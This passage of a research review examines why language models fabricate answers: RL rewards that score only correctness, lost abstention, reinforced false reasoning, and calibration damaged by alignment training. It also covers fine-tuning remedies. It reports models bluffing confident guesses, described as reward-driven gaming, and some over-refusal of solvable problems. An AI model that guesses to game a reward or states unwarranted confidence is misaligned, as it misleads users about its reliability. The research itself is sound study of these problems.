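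| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The remedy removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it for all four models.

Averaging several measures can hide a similar problem. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a study of medical reasoning, reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final outcome raised the correctness rating by 0.60 but lowered the factual support rating by 0.43. The composite of five ratings still rose, from 3.42 to 3.65.

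Benchmarks do not train models, and Kalai and colleagues accept that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". They argue instead that developers optimise for scores at every stage of their work. That is plausible, though their experiment shows only what a developer who cared about accuracy would do, not that any company has rejected a remedy to protect its scores. OpenAI released the small GPT-5 model even though it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA and abstained far more. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that subtracts a point for each error. The evidence for a direct effect of training rewards is stronger, because researchers can train a model with a given reward and measure what changes.

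### Training with right-or-wrong rewards

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train two models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from real search queries, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Abstention fell to zero early in training. The table also shows results for the same models after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the right answers, and without further training but with a prompt that allowed them to abstain.

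| Model | Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Prompt only | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| | SFT | 40.0% | 0.0% | 60.0% |
| | Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Prompt only | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| | SFT | 30.1% | 0.0% | 69.9% |
| | Right-or-wrong reward | 37.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% |

Errors rose by 18.5 points for Qwen but fell by 11.6 points for Llama. The difference comes from how often each model abstained to begin with. Llama had few abstentions to lose, and its accuracy rose by more than its abstentions fell. Qwen stopped abstaining on about a third of the questions and answered most of those wrongly. Qwen's errors also rose on TriviaQA (by 2.5 points) and on a set of biomedical questions (by 4.3 points), while Llama's fell on both.

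Training with a right-or-wrong reward can therefore remove every abstention and still reduce fabrication, if it improves the model's recall of facts it has already learned. Supervised fine-tuning also removed every abstention, but it left both models with more errors than the reward did.

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) uses the term "attempt inflation" for a rise in the share of questions a model tries to answer. It warns that developers can easily misread the resulting gains in accuracy. More attempts do not explain all of Qwen's gain, because the fine-tuned copy also answered every question and got only 30.1% right.

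### The hallucination tax

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested whether training models to answer solvable problems also leads them to answer questions that have no answer. They trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 solvable competition mathematics problems. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer, but only right answers earned a reward.

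After training, the models rarely refused unanswerable questions. On mathematics word problems with missing or contradictory information, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%, and the other three models ended at 1% or below. In one example, a model had to find the number erased from a list of consecutive integers. The problem was unsolvable because it omitted the original condition that the list started at 1. The model assumed a length for the list and answered 37.

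The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, which OpenAI's o3-mini had written by deleting key details or making them vague. Only "I don't know" earned the point on these problems. The table shows results after standard training and after training with the unanswerable problems.

| Model | Refusals, unanswerable mathematics | Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, school mathematics |
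|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

The smallest model barely changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training data. On a set of 40 harder competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 10 points across the four models. With half the data unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45%. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by contrast, reports that models readily learn to refuse unanswerable questions without getting worse at other tasks.

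Some of the lost accuracy may come from faulty training data. When Song and colleagues checked a sample of the problems that o3-mini had altered, about 13% did not meet their standard. Any of these that were still solvable would have taught the model to refuse problems it could solve.

Song and colleagues' tests can't establish their conclusion that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge. They base it on the finding that training on mathematics also raised refusals on factual questions. But those factual questions were all unanswerable, such as where all aliens live, and every answerable test was about mathematics or science. A model that had only learned to refuse unfamiliar kinds of question would also have scored 99%.

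The revised reward gives a point for refusing a question nobody can answer, such as the aliens question. But for a solvable problem beyond the model's ability, it still gives 0 for both a wrong answer and a refusal, so the model loses nothing by guessing in exactly the cases that define capability misalignment.

### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested already-released models on more than 35,000 questions, drawn from 20 datasets, that a model should not answer outright. Some questions leave out a necessary detail. For example, a dog's owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram but does not state the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, or concern events after the model's training. A language model judged whether each reply abstained, and its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

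The most relevant comparison uses Tülu 3, an open model series whose developers released the model after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training mostly increased appropriate abstention, except on questions with missing details. The final stage, reinforcement learning on mathematics and instructions that a program can check (RLVR), reduced it. This is direct evidence from a realistic training pipeline, but from only one family of models.

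In the benchmark's best-known result, two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they came from. The two were DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B. Abstention also fell in mathematics and science, the subjects their training had emphasised. The result shows that reasoning training can reduce abstention. But both models learned by imitating a stronger model's reasoning, not from right-or-wrong rewards of their own, so the result is weaker evidence than the Tülu comparison that the scoring rule caused the drop.

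Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite final answer. Letting s1.1 reason longer improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same on one mathematics dataset and got worse on another.

The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning makes models less likely to abstain. But it also cites work in which pipelines that combined supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) reduced hallucination, while either stage alone tended to increase it.

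### Rewarding false statements along the way

Scoring only the final answer leaves everything before it unchecked. A reasoning model might write that Mount Everest is in Arizona, correct itself, and still correctly answer a different question about the mountain. The reward then makes the whole text more likely, including the false statement.

Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, measured how much a model retains of the false statements it produces during post-training. They trained six open models with GRPO on trivia questions and on questions about a collection of articles and stories. They extracted false statements from reasoning that had led to right answers and turned each into a multiple-choice question with that statement as one of the options. They then asked these questions to copies of the model saved before and after it had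 produced the statement.

The models chose the false statement 4.83 percentage points more often after the reward. The increase was 0.17 points for unrewarded false statements about questions outside the training data. The effect was almost as large for rewarded statements that the model had immediately retracted as for the rest. It was strongest on the hardest questions. The models also became 7.23% less likely to abstain when asked about the facts they had got wrong.

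Picking a statement from a list is easier than producing it unprompted, so the figures do not measure how often the models fabricate in ordinary use. However, the probability the models gave to the false statements in free text also rose, which suggests that the effect is not limited to multiple choice.

### Are fabrications "shameless guesses"?

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks "hallucination" is the wrong word for models' fabrications. The March 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* compares a fabricating model to a student who doesn't know who negotiated a treaty and writes "John Smith", because a tiny chance of a point is better than none. Embarrassment would stop most students from doing this, but it doesn't stop a model, and training rewards the model's occasional lucky guess. On this reading, fabrication is a failure of alignment, not a sign that the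 model is confused.

Kalai and colleagues also compare models to students in an exam and call the results "bluffs", so they largely agree with Alexander about the incentive, but they differ on where it comes from. Alexander traces it to pretraining, where he says wrong guesses aren't penalised. A reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that pretraining does penalise a model, and that the penalty is larger the less probability the model gave to the actual next word. The objection is correct, since that penalty keeps base models calibrated. Alexander's description fits right-or-wrong rewards much better.

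The essay also claims that a model knows when it is guessing, because researchers have seen features associated with deception become active during hallucinations. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) gives this claim some support, reporting that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not. Another reader replied that brain activity can also differ between true and false memories even when people cannot tell them apart. So a signal that researchers can detect inside a model does not prove that the model "knows" anything in the ordinary sense, or that it uses the signal when it answers.

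Calling these errors guesses also becomes less accurate as training goes on. In Atmakuru and Goyal's experiments, a false statement that began as one possibility among several became easier for the model to recall once the statement had been rewarded. By then the model is partly repeating something it has learned, so a test for signs of guessing may no longer detect the error.

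## What alignment training does to calibration

Training a model to imitate example answers, match human preferences or earn right-or-wrong rewards can make it answer more confidently than its accuracy justifies. Researchers measure the combined effect of these methods by giving the same questions to a base model and to the aligned model built from it.

### Base and aligned versions of the same model

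OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has the best-known comparison of calibration before and after alignment training. It tests the models on a subset of MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions, and measures confidence by the probabilities they assign to the letters A to D. The base model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007, so its confidence and accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on average. The aligned model's ECE was 0.074, about ten times as high.

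GPT-4's calibration got worse after alignment, but the model did not become less capable. The versions from before and after alignment did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams OpenAI gave them, and the aligned version was much more accurate on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions.

The comparison reveals little about fabrication. One option is always right and none is "I don't know", so the test can't show whether a model invents an answer when it should abstain. It also doesn't measure the confidence users see, because a chatbot's replies don't display letter probabilities. The ECE doesn't show whether the aligned model was still more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Adding seven points to every confidence score would raise the ECE by about that much without changing how the answers rank.

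An aligned model's probabilities may also mean something different from a base model's, because training on reward concentrates probability on the preferred answer. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) gives this explanation for the poor calibration of models trained on human feedback. A model that put all its probability on its preferred answer would have an expected calibration error (ECE) equal to its error rate, even if it still had full information about which answers were doubtful.

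### Six pairs of open models

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) repeats the comparison on six pairs of open models. It also separates the effect of alignment from that of the chat template, the markers that tell an aligned model which text is the user's and which is its own. The base and aligned models were tested with the same plain prompt, and the aligned model was then tested again with its template. The table shows the aligned model's accuracy and Brier score with the template.

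| Model | Accuracy, base → aligned | ECE, base | ECE, aligned, plain prompt | ECE, aligned, chat template | Brier score, base → aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.171 → 0.201 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.123 → 0.143 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% → 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.171 → 0.246 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% → 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.114 → 0.143 |
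| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% → 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.197 → 0.416 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% → 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.142 → 0.245 |

On average, alignment alone raised accuracy by 3.7 points, ECE by 0.131 and the Brier score by 0.065. The template added another 1.1 points of accuracy, 0.027 of ECE and 0.015 of Brier score. Training therefore accounts for most of the increase in ECE and Brier score, but anyone who uses a model as a chatbot gets both effects.

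For both Gemma models and the smaller Qwen model, the final ECE is within three points of the error rate, as one would expect if the models gave nearly all their probability to one answer letter on every question. The Llama models' final probabilities were less extreme. The larger Llama model was wrong on 21% of questions but had an ECE of only 0.109.

Each aligned model went through several stages of training, so these pairs don't show which stage was responsible. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Zhu and colleagues, who blamed instruction tuning and synthetic training data for poor calibration. Yet supervised fine-tuning can also improve calibration, as it did when Xie and colleagues trained a Qwen model on the kinds of task they then tested. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) found no consistent change in calibration after fine-tuning in multimodal models, which process images as well as text.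 The harm seems to depend on the data and the reward rather than on further training itself.

Calibration also varies between generations of models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that exam answers that GPT-4 assigned an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. The study compares two different models, not one model before and after alignment training, so it can't isolate the effect of that training.

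Developers now publish very little about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. People outside the companies therefore largely don't know how much alignment changes the calibration of the strongest current models.

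### Answers presented as the model's own

The chat template makes calibration worse partly because it marks some text as the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each aligned model a question with one of the four options as the answer, then asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. The answer appeared either in the model's own turn or in the user's message. They tested all four options for each question, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong.

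The three measures of confidence were P(True), which is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether an answer is correct, a stated percentage, and a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". When the answer appeared in the model's own turn, average confidence was higher by 15.8, 18.1 and 26.8 points respectively, and expected calibration error (ECE) was higher by 0.098, 0.179 and 0.261.

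Since only one of the four options can be right, a consistent model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the average total was between 135% and 243% when the answers were in the user's message, and between 198% and 315% when they were in the model's turn. Some wrong answers got almost no confidence when they came from the user but up to 60% when they appeared to come from the model.

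Sycophancy would produce the opposite pattern, because a sycophantic model would trust the user's answer more. The researchers suggest that models treat having given an answer as evidence for it. But the experimenters had inserted most of these answers. The effect must therefore come from an answer's place in the conversation, and perhaps a little from wording, because the request for a percentage used "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

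The effect also appeared on school mathematics, TruthfulQA and MMLU questions without listed options, though it was uneven. For Qwen3 4B on the original MMLU questions, the ECE based on P(True) hardly changed. GPT-5.2, the one commercial model in the study, was 7.6 to 22.2 points more confident in answers from its own turn.

A chatbot's confidence is most inflated when a user asks whether it is sure of what it has just written. Pasting the answer into a new message, as though it came from the user, gives a better estimate without retraining. The totals above 100% show that this estimate is still too high.

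### How much of the signal survives rescaling

A rise in the ECE doesn't prove that a model has lost track of what it knows. In the earlier example where preference training cubed a model's probabilities, taking cube roots and rescaling the results to add up to 1 restores the original numbers. Temperature scaling generalises this repair. It replaces each probability pᵢ with

p̃ᵢ ∝ pᵢ^β

and chooses the one value of β that best fits a set of questions with known answers. A β below 1 flattens the probabilities. If alignment had sharpened the probabilities by the same power on every question, this would undo the damage completely.

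Tian and colleagues tested the calibration of chatbots from 2023. Companies often withhold their models' probabilities, so the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed with the most common answer as the model's confidence. The table gives the ECE on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The last two columns instead use confidence that the model stated as a number, either for a single guess or for the best of four.

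| Model | Agreement among samples | Agreement, rescaled | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.256 | 0.180 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.165 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.176 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.266 | 0.189 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

Rescaling removed between 3% and 30% of the error. Some of the remaining error may come from how confidence was measured. If all ten samples agree, the estimated confidence is 100%, and rescaling cannot lower it because 1 raised to any power is still 1.

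Probabilities taken directly from a model can have the same problem. In *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o Mini returned a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o did so on 22.7%. A more flexible recalibration brought the average ECE below 5% on most benchmarks. But any method that uses only the confidence number must give every answer at 1.0 the same new value. That value can match the average accuracy of those answers, which lowers the ECE, but it can't show which of them are wrong.

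Rescaling changes a model's confidence scores but does little to change how they rank its answers. Alignment training can worsen that ranking too. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) sampled 12 answers to each question from the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and measured how widely the answers differed in meaning. They calculated the AUROC, here the chance that a wrong answer comes with a wider spread than a right one.

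| Questions | Sampling | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 12 answers to one wording | 0.875 | 0.792 |
| TriviaQA | 2 answers to each of 6 wordings | 0.881 | 0.836 |
| Natural Questions | 12 answers to one wording | 0.778 | 0.681 |
| Natural Questions | 2 answers to each of 6 wordings | 0.779 | 0.731 |

When every sample used the same wording of a question, the chat model was clearly worse than the base model at signalling its errors. Spreading the same number of samples over six paraphrases closed about half of the gap and made almost no difference to the base model. The chat model's answers depended more on how a question was phrased, so repeated answers to one phrasing could agree even when a paraphrase would have produced a different answer. The chat model therefore still contained some of the missing information about its uncertainty, but a single prompt didn't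 reveal it.

Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose less probable words more often, also improved the AUROC in tests on GPT-3.5, but unlike paraphrasing, it reduced accuracy.

### Confidence stated in words

Tian and colleagues tested a simpler remedy, asking the model how confident it is. On TriviaQA, GPT-4's expected calibration error was 0.024 when it stated a probability along with its guess, compared with 0.078 when confidence was measured by agreement among samples. On SciQ, the large improvement came only when the prompt asked for four guesses with a probability for each. Asking for several guesses draws on the finding in psychology that considering alternatives makes people less overconfident. Having the model reason step by step before it answered did not help.

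The stated probabilities were closer to the truth on average, but they were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The researchers also measured how accurate each model would be if it answered only the questions on which it was most confident, averaged over every cut-off. On SciQ, GPT-4 scored 0.820 with agreement among samples and 0.815 with four guesses, while Llama 2 fell from 0.707 to 0.648. Stated confidence also remained poorly calibrated on TruthfulQA, where GPT-4's ECE was still 0.198 with four guesses.

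Newer tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues are less encouraging. Across the six aligned models they tested with the chat template, stated percentages had an average ECE of 0.61, compared with 0.22 for letter probabilities. But the two figures are not directly comparable. The percentages covered all four options, so a model that always stated 100% would have an ECE of 0.75, and one that always stated 25% would have an ECE of zero. Tian and colleagues asked models only about their own best guesses, which were right much more often. The ECE in the newer study is high mainly because the models failed to reject wrong answers that the prompt presented as their own.

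In Lee's study of handwritten exam answers, stated confidence was unrelated to correctness, or higher for wrong answers, in five of the six models. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident when the answers came without context, stating an average confidence of 67% while being right 94% of the time. These results may not carry over to questions of fact, but they show that a model's average confidence can be a poor guide to its accuracy, either too high or too low.

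Stated confidence matters despite these weaknesses because it is often the only kind a user gets. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that users, and software that acts on a model's replies, receive the text but not the probabilities behind it. They recommend that every test specify which kind of confidence it measures.

### The "can't answer" circuit

Researchers can also look for signs of ignorance inside a model. One tool is a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's activations to predict, for example, whether the model will answer correctly. The P(IK) output that Kadavath and colleagues added to their models served a similar purpose. To test whether the model uses the information a probe detects, researchers have to change the activations and see how the output changes.

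In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million features, which are units that often respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas or an unfamiliar name. They used the copy to trace which features contributed to a particular word, then strengthened or suppressed those features in the original model to check the explanation.

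Researchers tested a language model on a name it didn't recognise, Michael Batkin. When they gave it an unfinished sentence about the sport he plays, without the chat format, it completed the sentence with "pickleball". When they asked the same question in the chat format, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him. The researchers attribute the difference to fine-tuning, which trains the model not to guess when it acts as an assistant.

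The abstention came from a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and an assistant activate this group, so it is on by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features that represent a known person or a known answer suppress the group, and the model answers "Basketball". The model therefore abstains unless something looks familiar enough to suppress the group, so it doesn't need to detect that it lacks a fact.

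The interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the same features during the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave answers that suggested uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical".

The switch can misfire when the model recognises a name but lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study, the model answered that it could not confidently name one.

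In the Karpathy case, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. They inhibited the "can't answer" features, and the model produced the most plausible title it could. When the researchers suppressed the "known" features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The model had treated a familiar name as a sign that it knew a particular fact. This usually works, since a model tends to have many facts about the people it recognises. It should fail most often for people whose names are common in the training text but whose works or birthdays are not, although the study did not test this prediction.

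The researchers report that their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are the successes. Some interventions also failed, such as strengthening the "unknown name" features, which did not make the model abstain about Jordan. Many of the other effects required very strong changes. The circuit is probably one of several mechanisms that influence whether the model answers. Lindsey and colleagues note, however, that Ferrando and colleagues had found similar features for known and unknown entities and shown that they affect a model's judgement of whether it can answer.

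These experiments suggest that alignment changes how a model expresses its ignorance more than it erases the underlying signal. Alignment training distorts answer probabilities, but it can also teach a model to abstain, and that abstention relies on a real but crude internal signal of what is familiar. Some of the signal may still be lost, because paraphrasing recovered only half of the gap between the two versions of Llama 2. None of these studies ran the stricter test of training the same kind of probe on the base and aligned versions of a model and comparing how well each separates known facts from unknown ones.

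### What a truthful model has to give up

A base model's calibration is not always worth restoring. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the six base models to state their confidence as a percentage, the average ECE was 0.39, and for Gemma 3 27B it was 0.52. The aligned models did worse, but the base models were already poorly calibrated on this test, so alignment did not create the problem. Pretraining encourages accurate next-token probabilities but does little to train a model to state its confidence accurately. Reasoning before answering also worsened base models' calibration in the mathematics tests by Nakkiran and colleagues.

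A truthful model also has to lose one kind of calibration, its match with the training text. Kalai and colleagues mean this kind, which their theorem uses, when they write that aligned models "should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated".

Suppose that 98% of the texts that raise the question of someone's birthday give a date, and the other 2% say the date is unknown. If a model has no information about a particular person's birthday and matches these frequencies, it puts 98% of its probability on dates, spread evenly over the year, and gives a false date in 97.7% of its replies. A truthful model always replies that it doesn't know, so it makes no false statements. But it puts 100% of its probability on a reply that appears in 2% of the texts, so its calibration gap δ is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1.

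The argument applies to facts the model hasn't learned and questions it can decline. It doesn't justify the higher ECEs on MMLU, where the models could not abstain but could have given each answer letter a realistic probability without stating anything false. The aligned version of Gemma 3 4B instead gave nearly all its probability to letters that were right 58% of the time.

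## Fine-tuning models to stay within their knowledge and to say "I don't know"

If the target answers in supervised fine-tuning contain facts the model doesn't know, or include no examples of declining to answer, the model can learn to guess. Developers can remove the unknown facts from the targets, or add "I don't know" as the target for questions the model can't answer. Either way, they first have to estimate what their particular model knows.

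### Recall Rewrite

*Stick to What You Know* introduced Recall Rewrite, a procedure that takes a base model and a set of prompts with written answers. It produces new answers that contain only facts the base model can recall. A stronger model, GPT-5 mini, does all the work except the recalling:

1. GPT-5 mini splits each answer into separate claims and marks the ones that depend on knowledge. Opinions and general reasoning stay in the answer.
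2. It writes five questions about each marked claim.
3. The base model answers each question twice, without seeing the original answer.
4. GPT-5 mini judges whether each of the ten answers supports the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated. The claim counts as known if at least two questions produce a supporting answer and at most two produce a contradicting one.
5. GPT-5 mini rewrites the original answer without the unknown claims. If too little is left, it writes a refusal instead.

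In one training example, a volunteer wrote that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. Qwen3-4B gave the figure as 27% in all ten of its answers, which is dark matter's share of the universe's total mass and energy. The rewritten answer therefore leaves out the correct figure. In another example, the base model attributed lyrics from the Beatles' "Dear Prudence" to U2 all ten times, and the new target answer was a refusal.

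For Qwen3-4B, the procedure removed 8,199 of 39,853 knowledge-dependent claims and turned 302 of 3,467 answers into refusals. The calls to GPT-5 mini cost $43.98, or about 1.3 cents per prompt. At that rate, a million training examples would cost about $12,700, and the base model would have to write about 115 million short answers. Developers could reuse the questions for another base model but would have to collect and judge that model's answers.

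The probing also makes mistakes. About 19% of the removed claims had too few supporting answers but no contradicting ones. One removed claim was that Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania in 1596. Nine of the ten answers gave the right year, but the questions also asked for the city, and three answers got that wrong. The rewriter sometimes damages the text too. In one programming example, it replaced working code with a different structure because the base model had failed a question about the original.

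### What the rewritten answers changed

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the rewritten answers and compared it with copies trained on other versions of the same data. FLAME replaces the written answers with the base model's own. Evidence Rewrite also starts from the base model's answers, but checks them against Wikipedia. UNIT-cut keeps the written answers but removes claims that the base model gives a low probability. Each model then described 500 varied subjects and 500 people, and the table shows how many of its claims a fact-checking system found to be supported.

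| Training answers | Subjects: supported claims | Subjects: refusals | People: supported claims | People: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8,059 (76.6%) | 2 | 5,061 (36.0%) | 4 |
| FLAME | 7,882 (73.0%) | 6 | 5,066 (34.0%) | 6 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 7,842 (80.1%) | 1 | 3,663 (42.3%) | 6 |
| UNIT-cut | 8,111 (81.2%) | 0 | 5,043 (45.1%) | 3 |
| Recall Rewrite | 6,157 (84.2%) | 55 | 2,561 (56.2%) | 252 |

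These percentages imply that Recall Rewrite cut the number of unsupported claims about people from about 9,000 to 2,000 but also halved the number of supported ones. UNIT-cut removed about a third of the unsupported claims about people and lost almost none of the supported ones. A developer who needs informative answers might prefer UNIT-cut, even though its percentages are lower. FLAME did slightly worse than the original answers, probably because it uses the base model's own answers as targets, and those contain fabrications.

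Much of Recall Rewrite's advantage in describing people comes from its refusals. When the researchers kept the same filter but cut the number of refusals in training from 302 to 100, the model declined to describe 66 people instead of 252. Its supported share fell from 56.2% to 43.9%, slightly below UNIT-cut's. Recall Rewrite therefore combines removing unknown claims with training the model to refuse, and the removal accounts for only part of its effect.

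The method also worked on a second base model, OLMo 3 7B, where the supported share rose from 77.9% to 82.7% for subjects and from 37.3% to 47.3% for people. The developers of OLMo 3 have released their own versions from each stage of training. The version after supervised fine-tuning declined to describe 9 of the 500 people, compared with 200 after preference training and 229 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The supported share rose from 30.7% to 51.8% over the same stages. The later training taught more abstention than Recall Rewrite did in this case, so later training does not always encourage guessing.

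### Changing the loss instead of the answers

SEAL, short for selective abstention learning, leaves the target answers as they are and changes how strongly the model has to imitate them. It comes from the 2025 paper in which Huang and colleagues described the problem as "knowledge misalignment". They add a special reject token to the model's vocabulary. Whenever the model's most probable next token is not the correct one, training moves a share α of the target from the correct token to the reject token:

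α = τ × (1 − p(correct) / p(top))

Here p(top) is the probability of the model's first choice, and τ, set to 0.5, is the largest share that can move. If the correct token has a probability of 0.1 and the first choice 0.4, α is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. The loss for that token is

−(1 − α) × log p(correct) − α × log p(reject)

The model can therefore lower its loss by learning the fact or by giving more probability to the reject token. An extra term penalises the reject token when the model's first choice is already correct. Once the correct token becomes the first choice, α is zero and training continues as usual, so SEAL weakens the pressure to memorise an unknown fact but doesn't remove it.

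To answer a question, the trained model develops eight candidate texts at once (beam search) and lowers the scores of those in which the reject token was probable. It never outputs the reject token here, so it still answers every question. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying fame, was 32.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and 39.0% with SEAL. In biographies, the share of supported claims rose from 25.0% to 29.8%, but the base model had scored 33.1%. A much simpler method, fine-tuning only on examples about widely read Wikipedia subjects, reached 28.2%.

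SEAL had an advantage over the other methods in the comparison because it used beam search, while they always took the most probable next token. Xu and colleagues later tested SEAL without beam search, on questions that came with supporting documents. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, its average factual score was 2.1 points higher for Qwen3-8B, the same for Llama 3.1 8B and a point lower for Qwen3-4B.

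Xu and colleagues' own method, PRISM, needs annotated training answers. The annotations mark the passages that state facts and give each sentence a risk score between 0 and 1. A sentence that relies on a riskier earlier sentence inherits the higher score. PRISM then adds a penalty for high confidence in a risky target token:

−λ × risk × log(1 − p)

In this formula, p is the model's probability for the target token, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies only if the target token is the model's first choice and would still be if its probability shrank in proportion to the risk. At a risk of 1, the probability would shrink to zero, so the formula never penalises the riskiest tokens.

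PRISM raised the average factual score over ordinary fine-tuning by 0.5 points for Qwen3-4B, 2.8 for Qwen3-8B and 1.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. Increasing λ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered Qwen3-4B's average score on general tests from 77.1 to 73.3. These results are weak evidence about capability misalignment, because the factual tests supplied documents containing evidence for the answers. The risk scores also measure how well a sentence is supported, whereas Recall Rewrite measures whether a particular model can recall it.

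### Adding "I don't know" to the training data

The second repair starts with a set of questions and their correct answers. The model answers each question several times, and the experimenter calculates the share of correct answers. If the share reaches a chosen cut-off, the training target for that question is one of the model's own correct answers. Otherwise, the target is a fixed refusal. The experimenter then uses supervised fine-tuning to train the model on these targets.

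Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, applied this method to Llama 2 7B Chat with questions from TriviaQA. They sampled ten answers per question and counted a question as known only if all ten were right. The refusal they used began "This question is beyond the scope of my knowledge". Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, also used TriviaQA and ten samples, but their basic method counted a question as known if at least one answer was right.

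*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) had the model answer each training question once and compared the result with the correct answer. It then trained the model to give the correct answer in every case, followed by "I am sure" if the model had got it right and "I am unsure" if it had not. This teaches the model to warn the user about a guess, but it still trains the model on facts it doesn't know, which Recall Rewrite tries to avoid.

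A variant of R-Tuning doesn't need correct answers to sort the questions. It samples ten answers and calculates their entropy,

u = −Σⱼ pⱼ × log pⱼ

where pⱼ is the share of samples that gave answer j. If all ten agree, u is zero. The half of the questions with the highest entropy get "I am unsure". This variant usually ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the original did. But it always labels half of the questions as unsure, whether the model knows most of them or almost none.

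### Where to put the cut-off

If a model answers a question correctly in four out of ten samples, Yang and colleagues' basic method would label the question as known. Cheng and colleagues' method would label it as unknown, and neither label describes the model's knowledge well.

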